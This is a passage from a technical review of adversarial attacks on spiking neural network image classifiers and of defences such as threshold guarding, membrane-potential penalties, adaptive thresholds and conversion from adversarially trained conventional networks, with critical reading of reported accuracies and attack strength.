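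The same is true of natural corruptions. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, versions of the standard collections with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The networks train on clean pictures only, and their score is accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by clean accuracy. The paper's burst-firing network had the highest score and the highest clean accuracy, and a rival spiking network with similar clean accuracy scored lower. (The network that always answers "cat" would get a perfect score of 1, so the score means little without the clean accuracy beside it.)

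*Advancing Direct Training for Spiking Neural Networks with Circulate-Firing Neurons* (2026) likewise reports that its network loses accuracy more slowly than others under uniform noise, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts pixels severely. These results help in choosing between spiking designs. The batch-normalisation paper is still the best support here for an advantage over conventional networks, but that advantage appears at noise levels far above the perturbation sizes usually allowed in attacks.

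### The attack comparisons of 2019 and 2020

Marchisio and colleagues compared the networks under attack on a single test image, a handwritten 5 that the attack was meant to turn into a 3. Each round changed ten pixels within a small window, and the attack stopped when a measure of visible distortion exceeded 22. With a 5-by-5-pixel window, the conventional network's probability for "3" rose from 0.9 to 63.7 percent. The spiking network's peaked at 31.1 percent and fell to 11.8 percent one round later, so the attack failed.

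With a window of 7 by 7 pixels, the attack fooled both networks. The spiking network gave "3" a probability of 50.6 percent at a distortion of 10.9, although it went back to "5" in the next round. The conventional network was not fooled until the distortion reached 21.2. Measured by the smallest change that causes an error, the spiking network was more fragile in this case. The random spikes that encode the image may partly explain its erratic probabilities.

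Sharmin and colleagues published a much more substantial comparison in 2020, with carefully matched networks. Neither the spiking nor the conventional networks had bias terms or batch normalisation, and their clean accuracies were within 3 points. "Trained" below means a converted network that they trained further with surrogate gradients. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the black-box images came from a separately trained conventional network with the same layout. All figures are accuracies in percent.

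| Network and dataset | Type | Clean | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | Black-box FGSM | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 90.0 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| | Converted spiking | 89.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| | Trained spiking | 89.3 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 16.0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 88.0 | 28.9 | 1.9 | 56.7 | 41.5 |
| | Converted spiking | 87.5 | 28.8 | 1.4 | 56.8 | 41.6 |
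| | Trained spiking | 86.1 | 31.3 | 4.9 | 56.8 | 46.5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 67.1 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| | Converted spiking | 66.8 | 10.5 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| | Trained spiking | 64.4 | 15.5 | 6.3 | 21.4 | 16.5 |

The trained spiking networks did at least as well as the others in every black-box test and beat the conventional network by up to 6.7 points. Under white-box PGD, they were 2 to 3 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points behind on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 lead is small in practical terms. Of the images that VGG5 classified correctly before the attack, PGD caused the conventional network to misclassify about 98 percent and the trained spiking network about 96 percent.

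Sharmin and colleagues attribute the reversal on CIFAR-100 to differences in attack strength between the two kinds of network. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies equally to the white-box results in which the spiking networks were more robust.

The converted networks also have firing thresholds, yet they were no more robust than the conventional ones. Encoder noise explains this fairly well. Sharmin and colleagues used 2,500 time steps for the converted networks, which leaves about 3 brightness levels of noise in a mid-grey pixel. The trained VGG5 used 100 steps, with about 13 levels of noise, and the other two trained networks used 200 steps, with about 9 levels. The noisiest network had the largest black-box advantage under PGD. When Kundu and colleagues later removed the noise with direct encoding, their deeper spiking networks did worse than the conventional ones.

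A second table in the same paper makes the headline figures less certain. It lists 4.7 percent for the conventional network, 11.6 for the converted one and 9.7 for the trained one on what appears to be the same black-box PGD test on VGG5. The corresponding FGSM figures agree with the main table to within 0.1 points. In the second table, the trained network leads the conventional one by 5.0 points, and the converted network moves ahead of both.

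That second table also compares attack images from different sources. PGD images computed on one trained spiking VGG5 reduced another's accuracy to 17.0 percent, while images computed on a conventional VGG5 reduced it to 9.7 percent. Sharmin and colleagues conclude that attacks crafted on conventional networks are stronger. Their white-box attacks on the spiking networks were probably too weak as well, since they relied on the same surrogate gradients as the attacks crafted on another spiking network.

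### Thresholds, time windows and very large budgets

If the firing threshold filters out perturbations, we might expect robustness to rise with $V_{th}$. In *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) trained spiking versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. They varied the threshold and the number of time steps, discarded combinations with less than 70 percent clean accuracy, and attacked the rest with white-box PGD.

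Robustness varied widely with $V_{th}$ and $T$. With $V_{th} = 0.25$ and $T = 56$, accuracy fell from 95 to 8 percent at a budget of 1. With $V_{th} = 0.75$ and $T = 72$, it started at 97 percent and lost only 6 percent. At a budget of 1.5, the spiking network with $V_{th} = 1$ and $T = 48$ beat the conventional LeNet-5 by up to 85 points, but the one with $V_{th} = 2.25$ and $T = 56$ did worse than LeNet-5.

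So there was no steady trend with the threshold. Even clean accuracy varied erratically. Some combinations scored below 16 percent while neighboring ones scored above 89 percent, which suggests that many of the differences came from chance variation in how well training went. As the scaling argument showed, the threshold is also hard to interpret without the weights. El-Allami and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spiking networks are inherently robust, provided the engineer chooses the right combination.

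The size of the budgets is a more serious problem. El-Allami and colleagues do not give the unit of $\varepsilon$, but the PGD formula they print uses the sign of the gradient, which normally goes with a limit per pixel. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace a digit with any other image. The strongest possible attack would then reduce the accuracy of any deterministic network that gives at least two different answers to zero. An accuracy of 91 percent would only mean that PGD had failed to find existing images that the network misclassifies.

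The conventional network's results suggest a different scale, because its accuracy began to fall sharply only above 0.5. Programs for handwritten digits often divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31. On that scale, a budget of 1 is about 79 brightness levels and a budget of 1.5 is about 118. With the larger budget, an attacker could still reduce the contrast between black and white to about 8 percent of the original, so high accuracy would again suggest that the attack had failed.

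The figures become plausible if $\varepsilon$ instead limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation. A norm of 1.5, spread evenly over 784 pixels, is only about 14 levels per pixel. Without the unit, readers can't tell whether the network is robust or the attack is broken, so the 85-point advantage shouldn't count as evidence for either.

### Undefended networks on colour photographs

More recent baselines largely contradict the claim that spiking networks are robust without a defence. The first three rows below come from the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, which uses four time steps, and the last from the 2024 paper by Ding and colleagues, which uses eight. WRN-16 is a wide residual network with 16 layers. The perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

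| Network and dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 14.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WRN-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.5 | 6.4 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 5.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 10.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

These results are more trustworthy than the high accuracies reported in 2020, because a successful attack produces an image that the network misclassifies, so it needs no check for gradient masking. The FGSM column also shows that a single-step test can overstate a network's robustness. WRN-16 still classified 14.1 percent of images correctly after FGSM, but it misclassified all of them after an attack with seven smaller steps within the same budget.

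Training on random noise does little to protect spiking networks against adversarial attack. Ding and colleagues trained a spiking VGG11 with an adjustable leak on images with Gaussian noise of 8 levels. Its accuracy was 92.4 percent on clean images but only 0.18 percent under a seven-step PGD attack. Adding their penalty on membrane perturbations raised accuracy under attack to 0.23 percent.

The baselines don't show that spiking networks are less robust than conventional ones, because a conventional network without a defence also falls to near-zero accuracy at this budget (0.12 percent in the comparison by Wu and colleagues). Smaller budgets would be more informative. In their 2022 study of surrogates, Xu and colleagues attacked a directly trained spiking VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 1.6 brightness levels. The attack fooled the network on a third of the images it had classified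 correctly, and doubling the budget raised this to two thirds. A spiking ResNet did somewhat better, at 21 and 43 percent. Xu and colleagues did not run the same series on a conventional network, and the field needs that comparison.

Comparing networks after adversarial training also avoids a tie at zero. Xu and colleagues applied two methods developed for conventional networks to a spiking ResNet-18. The first combines TRADES with ten million additional training images from an image generator. The resulting network had 66.8 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the strongest attack succeeded on 56.0 percent of the images the network had classified correctly, leaving about 29 percent robust accuracy. The second, friendly adversarial training, stops each training attack soon after it causes an error. It gave 73.2 percent clean accuracy and about 20 percent robust accuracy.

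Xu and colleagues say the second network isn't as robust as published conventional ones, and suggest that the method may need adapting to spiking neurons. The networks aren't a matched pair, so this is weak evidence that spiking networks gain less from adversarial training, and even weaker evidence for an inherent advantage. In 2023, Bu and colleagues also concluded from their own attack that rate-coded networks of LIF neurons are "not secure".

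### Spiking ResNets that seem to resist

Luu and Luu (2026) report in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* that some undefended spiking networks withstand PGD better than adversarially trained ones, which seems to contradict these baselines. They tested two families of residual networks. In a SEW-ResNet, the shortcut joins a block's output after the block's last neurons fire, while in the older Spiking-ResNet it joins before they fire.

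All the networks used neurons without leak and ran for ten time steps. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD ran for seven steps. The last column gives PGD accuracy as a share of clean accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

| Network and dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 73.8 | 47.0 | 34.3 | 47 |
| SEW-ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 40.6 | 55 |
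| SEW-ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 42.2 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 32 |
| SEW-ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 41 |
| Spiking-ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 48 |
| Spiking-ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 21.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Spiking-ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 20.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 12 |

Clean accuracy is very low for these datasets. The SEW-ResNets are almost 20 points behind the undefended WRN-16 on CIFAR-10 and more than 30 behind it on CIFAR-100, so they don't meet the condition of equal clean accuracy. But low clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. The three Spiking-ResNets have similarly low clean accuracy, yet the smallest keeps 48 percent of its accuracy under PGD while the other two keep 8 and 12 percent. All three have firing thresholds, so something else must explain the difference.

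Luu and Luu attribute the robustness of the SEW-ResNets to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. Part of the sparsity comes from the spiking neurons and part from max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch and so sends a zero gradient to all the others. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole patch, SEW-ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD dropped from 34.3 to 25.7 percent, while its clean accuracy rose from 73.8 to 75.8 percent.

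This would be expected whether sparse gradients protect the network or merely hinder the attack. Luu and Luu acknowledge that misleading gradients may have influenced their results. They checked the size of the gradients and found it stable, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a poor direction. They also call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients, because they consider conventional white-box attacks ineffective against such networks.

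The input encoding is another possible cause. Luu and Luu used phase coding, which roughly sends a pixel's brightness as a binary number, one digit per time step, with the first digit counting most. A brightness of 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, so it produces spikes at the first and third steps. The true derivative of such an encoder is zero almost everywhere, like that of a spike, and they don't explain how their attack deals with this.

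Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself offers little protection. They attacked a directly encoded SEW-ResNet18 with four time steps, which had a clean accuracy of 81.1 percent on CIFAR-10. With the same budget and the same type of surrogate, APGD succeeded on 92.3 percent of the images the network had classified correctly, leaving an overall robust accuracy of about 6 percent. A fair retest of the phase-coded networks would use APGD with many steps and a smooth substitute for the encoder's derivative, followed by an attack that needs no gradients.

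### Transfer between network types

Black-box results like those of Sharmin and colleagues depend on how well attack images transfer from one network to another. Xu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 for twelve networks, including spiking networks, conventional convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, ran four attacks on the first network with a budget of about 8/255, and recorded the highest error rate that any of the attacks caused on the second.

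The table below gives some of the results, in percent. Each row is the network used to compute the attack, and each column is the network that classified the attacked images.

| Attack computed on | SEW-ResNet | Spiking VGG-16, trained | Spiking VGG-16, converted | Conventional VGG-16 | Conventional ResNet-20 | Transformer ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW-ResNet | 92.0 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
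| Spiking VGG-16, trained | 15.3 | 89.9 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 6.5 |
| Spiking VGG-16, converted | 14.2 | 45.1 | 60.1 | 76.1 | 53.4 | 6.5 |
| Conventional VGG-16 | 14.4 | 65.4 | 98.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 10.9 |
| Conventional ResNet-20 | 15.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 98.3 | 13.7 |
| Transformer ViT-L-16 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 15.2 | 99.0 |

The SEW-ResNet shows most clearly that a network can resist transferred attacks without being robust. Attacks computed on the two conventional networks in the table fooled it only about 15 percent of the time, but attacks computed on the network itself succeeded 92 percent of the time. It resisted attacks from the trained spiking VGG-16 just as well as those from the conventional networks, so its protection came from being different from the other networks, whether or not they were spiking.

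Xu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer well between conventional and converted spiking networks but poorly between conventional and directly trained ones. The first claim is convincing, because a converted network keeps the weights of a conventional one and up to 99.1 percent of the attacks transferred. The second fits only the SEW-ResNet, since 65 to 67 percent of conventional attack images fooled the directly trained spiking VGG-16. In the opposite direction the rate was 44 to 52 percent, so here too the conventional networks produced the stronger attacks.

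Transfer is also low between some conventional networks. Images computed on ViT-L-16 fooled the conventional VGG-16 in 9.9 percent of cases and the trained spiking one in 10.0 percent. Images computed on BiT, a large conventional network, fooled the conventional VGG-16 in only 6.1 percent of cases, although both networks are convolutional. Xu and colleagues suspect that this is because BiT was first trained on a much larger collection of pictures and uses a different image size.

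White-box attacks, which are computed on the target network itself, fooled the trained spiking VGG-16 slightly more often than the conventional one, 89.9 percent of the time compared with 83.9 percent. They fooled the converted network only 60.1 percent of the time, but the attack was too weak to show robustness, since images computed on the conventional VGG-16 fooled the same network 98.1 percent of the time. Images computed on this converted network, which ran for five time steps, also fooled a ten-step version 96.8 percent of the time. In their separate test of surrogates, Xu and colleagues fooled a converted VGG-16 94.1 percent of the time.

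If attacks transfer so poorly that a spiking network and a transformer rarely make the same mistake, a system could defend itself by running both and rejecting any image on which they disagree. Xu and colleagues designed the Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation attack to defeat such combinations. At each step, it tries several surrogates on the spiking network and keeps the one that raises the loss most. It then adds up the gradients of all the networks, using weights that it adjusts for each pixel as it goes.

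Xu and colleagues count this attack as successful only if the same image fools both networks. On pairs of a spiking network and a transformer, it was up to 91.4 percent more effective than conventional white-box attacks such as APGD, and on pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks it was about three times as effective. An attacker who knows both networks can therefore find images that fool both, even though images made for one rarely fool the other.

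## Training that keeps neurons away from the threshold

If attacks work by pushing neurons across their firing thresholds, training that keeps neurons further from those thresholds should make a network harder to attack. Several defences use this approach or a similar one, so their results also test whether thresholds filter out small perturbations. If thresholds do protect a network in this way, the defences should raise its robust accuracy, and the gain should persist under attacks with many steps.

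### Threshold Guarding Optimization

In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for every membrane potential that comes too close to the threshold:

$$\max(0,\; \delta - |V - V_{th}|)$$

Here $\delta$ is the width of the guarded zone on each side of the threshold. With $\delta = 0.3$ and a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.2 and a potential of 0.6 incurs none. The penalty pushes a potential of 0.9 down and one of 1.1 up. Its weight in the loss starts at zero and rises gradually during training, because a large initial weight kept the networks from learning the task.

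Some neurons stay near the threshold anyway because the classification depends on them. To protect these neurons, Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the potentials, so that the probability of firing rises gradually around the threshold instead of jumping. The noise has a variance of 0.4 (a standard deviation of 0.63), and the threshold is 1. By the flip formula given earlier, a neuron with a margin of 0.3 then has about a 32 percent chance of flipping, so the noise partly undoes the benefit of moving neurons away from the threshold.

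They tested the method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), on WRN-16 with four time steps. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, in percent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary + TGO | 88.8 | 51.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial | 91.3 | 39.1 | 21.2 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
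| Adversarial + TGO | 88.2 | 63.0 | 42.5 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Adversarial with limits on the weights | 91.4 | 42.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| The same + TGO | 87.3 | 69.2 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 33.1 |

Without adversarial training, TGO raises accuracy under the one-step attack FGSM by 37 points, but 40 steps of PGD still find a harmful change for almost every image. TGO makes these changes harder to find in one step but does not remove them.

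The gains from TGO look more reliable with adversarial training, but they also shrink as the attack gets longer. When the attack goes from 7 to 40 steps, accuracy drops by 8 points without TGO and by 22 points with it. Accuracy with TGO was still falling at 40 steps, so a longer attack would probably narrow the gap further.

### A bound that uses surrogate gradients

Wang and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on how much an attack can change the network's output. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a smooth function $f$ and a sufficiently small budget $\varepsilon$, they derive

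$$\max_{\|\Delta x\| \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^2\,\|J\|^2$$

Surrogate gradients are largest near the threshold. Moving neurons away from it therefore makes $J$ smaller, which lowers the bound.

The derivation assumes that $f$ is continuously differentiable, but a spiking network isn't. Its true $J$ is zero for almost every image, so the bound would also be zero, which would rule out attacks that succeed. Surrogate gradients give a nonzero $J$, but it describes a smooth approximation of the network, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the real one.

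The surrogate version of $J$ describes the gradient available to an attacker using the same surrogate, so a smaller $J$ may only mean a weaker attack. A second bound in the paper avoids surrogates by considering each possible firing pattern separately, but it leaves out the jumps between patterns.

### Stronger attacks and the ablation

Wang and colleagues also ran APGD and a multi-targeted version of PGD, which perturbs each image towards several wrong classes. Because the network's neurons are noisy, they averaged the attacker's gradient over three random samples of the noise.

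They compared TGO with the method of *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, which adds a penalty that makes the gradient with respect to the pixels sparser. All three networks below are WRN-16s adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, and the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | APGD, 7 steps | APGD, 20 steps | APGD, 40 steps | Multi-targeted, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
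| Adversarial only | 68.6 | 9.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| + sparse gradients | 62.8 | 14.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| + TGO | 64.5 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

TGO's lead over sparse-gradient training shrinks from 4.4 points to 0.3 under APGD, and to 0.1 under the multi-targeted attack. The lead was still 3.1 points under ordinary PGD with 40 steps, for which Wang and colleagues mention no averaging over the noise. Some of that lead probably came from noise disrupting the attack. Both methods keep about twice the robust accuracy of adversarial training alone, but lose 4 to 6 points of clean accuracy. Three draws of the noise are very few, so even the 7.5 percent may be too high.

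The ablation, which switches the two parts of TGO on separately, is the most direct test of whether margins protect. Wang and colleagues ran it on VGG11 and CIFAR-100. The results below are for adversarial training with limits on the weights, in percent:

| Added to training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| Margin penalty | 61.4 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| Noisy neurons | 68.1 | 25.2 | 9.1 |
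| Both | 63.3 | 33.8 | 9.3 |

The margin penalty alone improves accuracy under FGSM but slightly lowers it under 40 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy is about 10 percent of clean accuracy with or without the penalty. The noise alone accounts for almost all of the gain under PGD and does not lower clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues say that the two parts reinforce each other. Under FGSM they do, since the combined gain of 13 points is more than the sum of the separate gains of 5.3 and 4.3. Under 40-step PGD, however, adding the penalty to the noise brings only 0.2 points.

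The penalty's failure is hard to attribute to margins that stayed narrow, because the paper reports that TGO reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40 percent. The result comes from only one network on one dataset, but it is the opposite of what the margin argument predicts. The gain from noise is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't specify whether the attack in the ablation averaged over the noise.

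TGO's results on event-camera data are more favourable. On CIFAR10-DVS, adding TGO to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 72.2 to 74.1 percent and accuracy under 50-step PGD from 44.2 to 46.2 percent. The success rate of an attack on the raw events fell from 44.3 to 31.0 percent. These tests had no ablation, so the gains may again come from the noise.

### Moving potentials out of the surrogate's range

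*MPD-SGR* describes a penalty on a whole distribution of potentials. It treats the potentials in each channel (a group of neurons that share weights) as a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean that lies $\mu$ from the threshold. A triangular surrogate is zero for neurons further than $\gamma$ from the threshold. The penalty is the share of potentials inside that range:

$$\Omega = \Pr\left(|V - V_{th}| < \gamma\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\gamma-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

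With $\gamma = 1$ and $V_{th} = 1$, the values used in the experiments, the range runs from 0 to 2.

The reported gains in robustness are large compared with the loss of clean accuracy. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with eight time steps, accuracy under 7-step PGD rose from 0.9 to 20.6 percent without adversarial training and from 23.0 to 33.4 percent with it. Without adversarial training, clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points according to the main text, or 1.8 according to the appendix. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.01 to 5.7 percent and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

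Training can lower $\Omega$ in two ways, but only one protects the network. Suppose the potentials have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then about 48 percent of them lie within the range, and an attack that raises every potential by 0.01 flips 0.24 percent of the neurons.

Doubling the incoming weights doubles the spread of the potentials, which lowers $\Omega$ to 34 percent. But the same attack now raises every potential by 0.02 and flips 0.35 percent of the neurons, so the network is easier to disturb even though the penalty is lower. Lowering the mean to $-1$ instead reduces $\Omega$ to 16 percent and the flipped share to 0.05 percent, but the share of neurons that fire also drops from 16 to 2 percent.

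In the layers that *MPD-SGR* plots, training both lowered the mean and increased the spread. The fall in $\Omega$ therefore doesn't measure how much less sensitive the network became.

A second problem is that the attacks compute their gradients with the same surrogate whose range the training tries to keep neurons out of, so they would weaken even if the network were just as fragile as before. An attacker could use a wider surrogate, but the experiments include no such attack. The main alternative was a gradient based on firing rates, which left accuracy higher, at 27.2 percent, in the CIFAR-10 test without adversarial training. The experiments also did not test APGD or try several surrogates per image.

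*MPD-SGR* checks for gradient masking, but the results are less reassuring than they look. In one check, an attack with no limit on perturbation size should reduce accuracy to about zero. The paper counts a drop to 10 percent as a pass because that is the accuracy expected from random guessing, although it is still well above zero.

Tests with random noise give better evidence because they need no gradient. With the penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Gaussian noise rose from 24.7 to 53.0 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for sparse-gradient training. The penalty evidently makes networks less sensitive to random changes, though not necessarily to adversarial ones.

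Sparse-gradient training did worse in the same comparison. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-100, it reached 17.1 percent accuracy under 7-step PGD, against 22.2 percent for the range penalty, and its clean accuracy was 8 points lower. But it kept most of its benefit in a harder test, the 2025 re-tests with adaptive surrogates.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Geng and Li leave the potentials alone and let each threshold respond to them. They first train an ordinary LIF network and record each neuron's average potential $V^*(t)$ over the clean training images. In a second network, the threshold then changes while the network runs:

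$$\frac{dV_{th}}{dt} = \theta\,\left(V(t) - V^*(t)\right)$$

Training sets the rate $\theta$ for each neuron. With $\theta = 0.2$, a potential that is 0.3 above its average raises the threshold by 0.06 per time step. An attack that pushes a neuron's potential up therefore also raises the threshold that the potential must reach. The average is taken over all training images, so an unusual but clean image triggers the same correction.

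Their theory models the disturbance as a random walk. Under that assumption, the error in an ordinary neuron's potential grows without limit over time, while the adaptive neuron's error stays bounded. But an attacked photograph under direct encoding produces a constant disturbance in the first layer, and in that case an ordinary leaky neuron's error stays bounded too. Their equation predicts that the adaptive neuron's error eventually disappears under a constant disturbance, but the networks run for only five time steps, which leaves little time for this.

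Geng and Li highlight a rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy under 7-step PGD from 0.5 to 43.3 percent, but the second network had both adaptive thresholds and adversarial training, while the first had neither. Adversarial training alone gives 12.4 percent, and adaptive thresholds alone give 15.3 percent.

They did use stronger attacks than most, including three versions of APGD, and gave the attacker access to the changing thresholds. The adversarially trained network with adaptive thresholds kept 38 to 42 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the three APGD attacks. On CIFAR-100, adaptive thresholds raised accuracy under the strongest APGD attack from 5.4 to 10.2 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 68.7 to 64.6 percent.

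Without adversarial training, the adaptive thresholds gave almost no protection on CIFAR-100. PGD with 40 steps reduced accuracy to 0.02 percent, while APGD, usually the stronger attack, reduced it to 2.6 percent. Geng and Li used only a sigmoid surrogate, so the high CIFAR-10 figures still need to be tested with several types.

### How much comes from adversarial training

The published results roughly separate each method's effect from the effect of adversarial training. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout. The attacks differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

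| Method and test | Neither | Method alone | Adversarial training alone | Both | Clean accuracy, adversarial training alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGO, CIFAR-10, 40-step PGD | 0.0 | 0.45 | 12.9 | 20.1 | 91.3 → 88.2 |
| Sparse gradients, CIFAR-100, 40-step PGD | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 68.6 → 62.8 |
| Range penalty, CIFAR-10, 7-step PGD | 0.9 | 20.6 | 23.0 | 33.4 | 91.4 → 90.7 |
| Adaptive thresholds, CIFAR-10, APGD | 0.7 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 38.9 | 91.9 → 90.0 |

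In the two tests with 40 attack steps, the methods have almost no effect on their own, and adversarial training alone achieves about two thirds of the combined result. The range penalty seems to do much better alone, but it was tested with only seven steps, and its baselines also include limits on the weights. For adaptive thresholds, the gain from combining them with adversarial training is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The two may complement each other, but an interaction this large is also a reason to try other attacks before attributing the gain to the thresholds.

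The adversarial training was mild. These networks trained on images perturbed by at most 2/255, using one or two attack steps, and were then tested against attacks with four times that perturbation limit. Stronger training takes a lot of computation because every attack step requires a backward pass through all the time steps. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* reports that training with larger perturbations can also be unstable.

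### Borrowing robustness from a conventional network

That paper addresses this by doing most of the adversarial training on a conventional network, using attacked images, before converting it to a spiking one. After conversion, it fine-tunes the weights and thresholds together, using TRADES with a single-step attack.

The fine-tuning was the same for every starting network, so the results show how much the conventional training contributed. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.7 percent when the conventional network had been trained only on clean images, 13.2 percent after standard adversarial training, and 19.7 percent after TRADES. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5 percent to 92.1 and 91.4 percent, respectively. Training a spiking network directly with TRADES gave a robust accuracy of 6.7 percent.

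The thresholds had a small effect by comparison. Keeping them fixed during fine-tuning reduced the 13.2 percent to 11.5 percent. The method also lowers every threshold before fine-tuning so that enough spikes get through. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowers them to 30 percent of their original values, which is surprising if high thresholds are what protect a network.

These figures are more credible than most because the attacker could try 19 gradients on every image and needed only one to succeed. Under FGSM, the TRADES-based network's accuracy was 71.5 percent when the attacker used only the surrogate gradient from training, and 41.4 percent when it could use all 19. Under 7-step PGD, the full set lowered the accuracy of an earlier defence, adversarial training with limits on the weights, from 21.2 to 13.5 percent. The experiments above did not test TGO, the range penalty or adaptive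 thresholds in this way.

The paper's spiking networks showed no advantage over conventional ones under white-box attack, but they did better against the gradient-free Square attack. After 5,000 queries per image, the converted network with standard adversarial training was still 50.2 percent accurate, compared with 33.0 percent for the conventional network it came from.

But the white-box attack reduced the same spiking network's accuracy to 13.2 percent, so Square missed harmful versions of at least 37 percent of the test images. A spiking network's scores change in jumps, so many of Square's trial changes may have left the scores unchanged and given the search no guidance. That makes a spiking network harder to attack with limited access, which has some practical value, but it doesn't make the network robust in the worst case.

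*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* extends the method to networks in which 90 percent of the weights are zero. It also compares the spiking network with its conventional counterpart at several budgets. These are the accuracies for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Test | Conventional | Converted spiking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| APGD, budget 2/255 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
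| APGD, budget 4/255 | 57.9 | 47.9 |
| APGD, budget 8/255 | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Square, budget 8/255, 500 queries | 61.1 | 52.3 |
| Square, budget 8/255, 5,000 queries | 32.7 | 36.3 |

The spiking network is 17 points behind in accuracy at 2/255 and catches up only at 8/255. If thresholds filtered out small perturbations, its advantage should be greatest at the smallest budget. According to the paper, the white-box figures aren't directly comparable because the attack on the spiking network uses several surrogates. But a stronger attack on the spiking network could only lower its accuracy and widen its deficit at 2/255.

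Clean accuracy doesn't explain the deficit either. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the dense versions of the two networks had almost the same clean accuracy, 57.7 percent for the conventional network and 58.0 percent for the spiking one. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, accuracy fell to 39.6 percent for the conventional network and 25.8 percent for the spiking one. Some of the deficit may come from the spiking network's brief single-step fine-tuning, which is much weaker than the conventional network's ten-step adversarial training.
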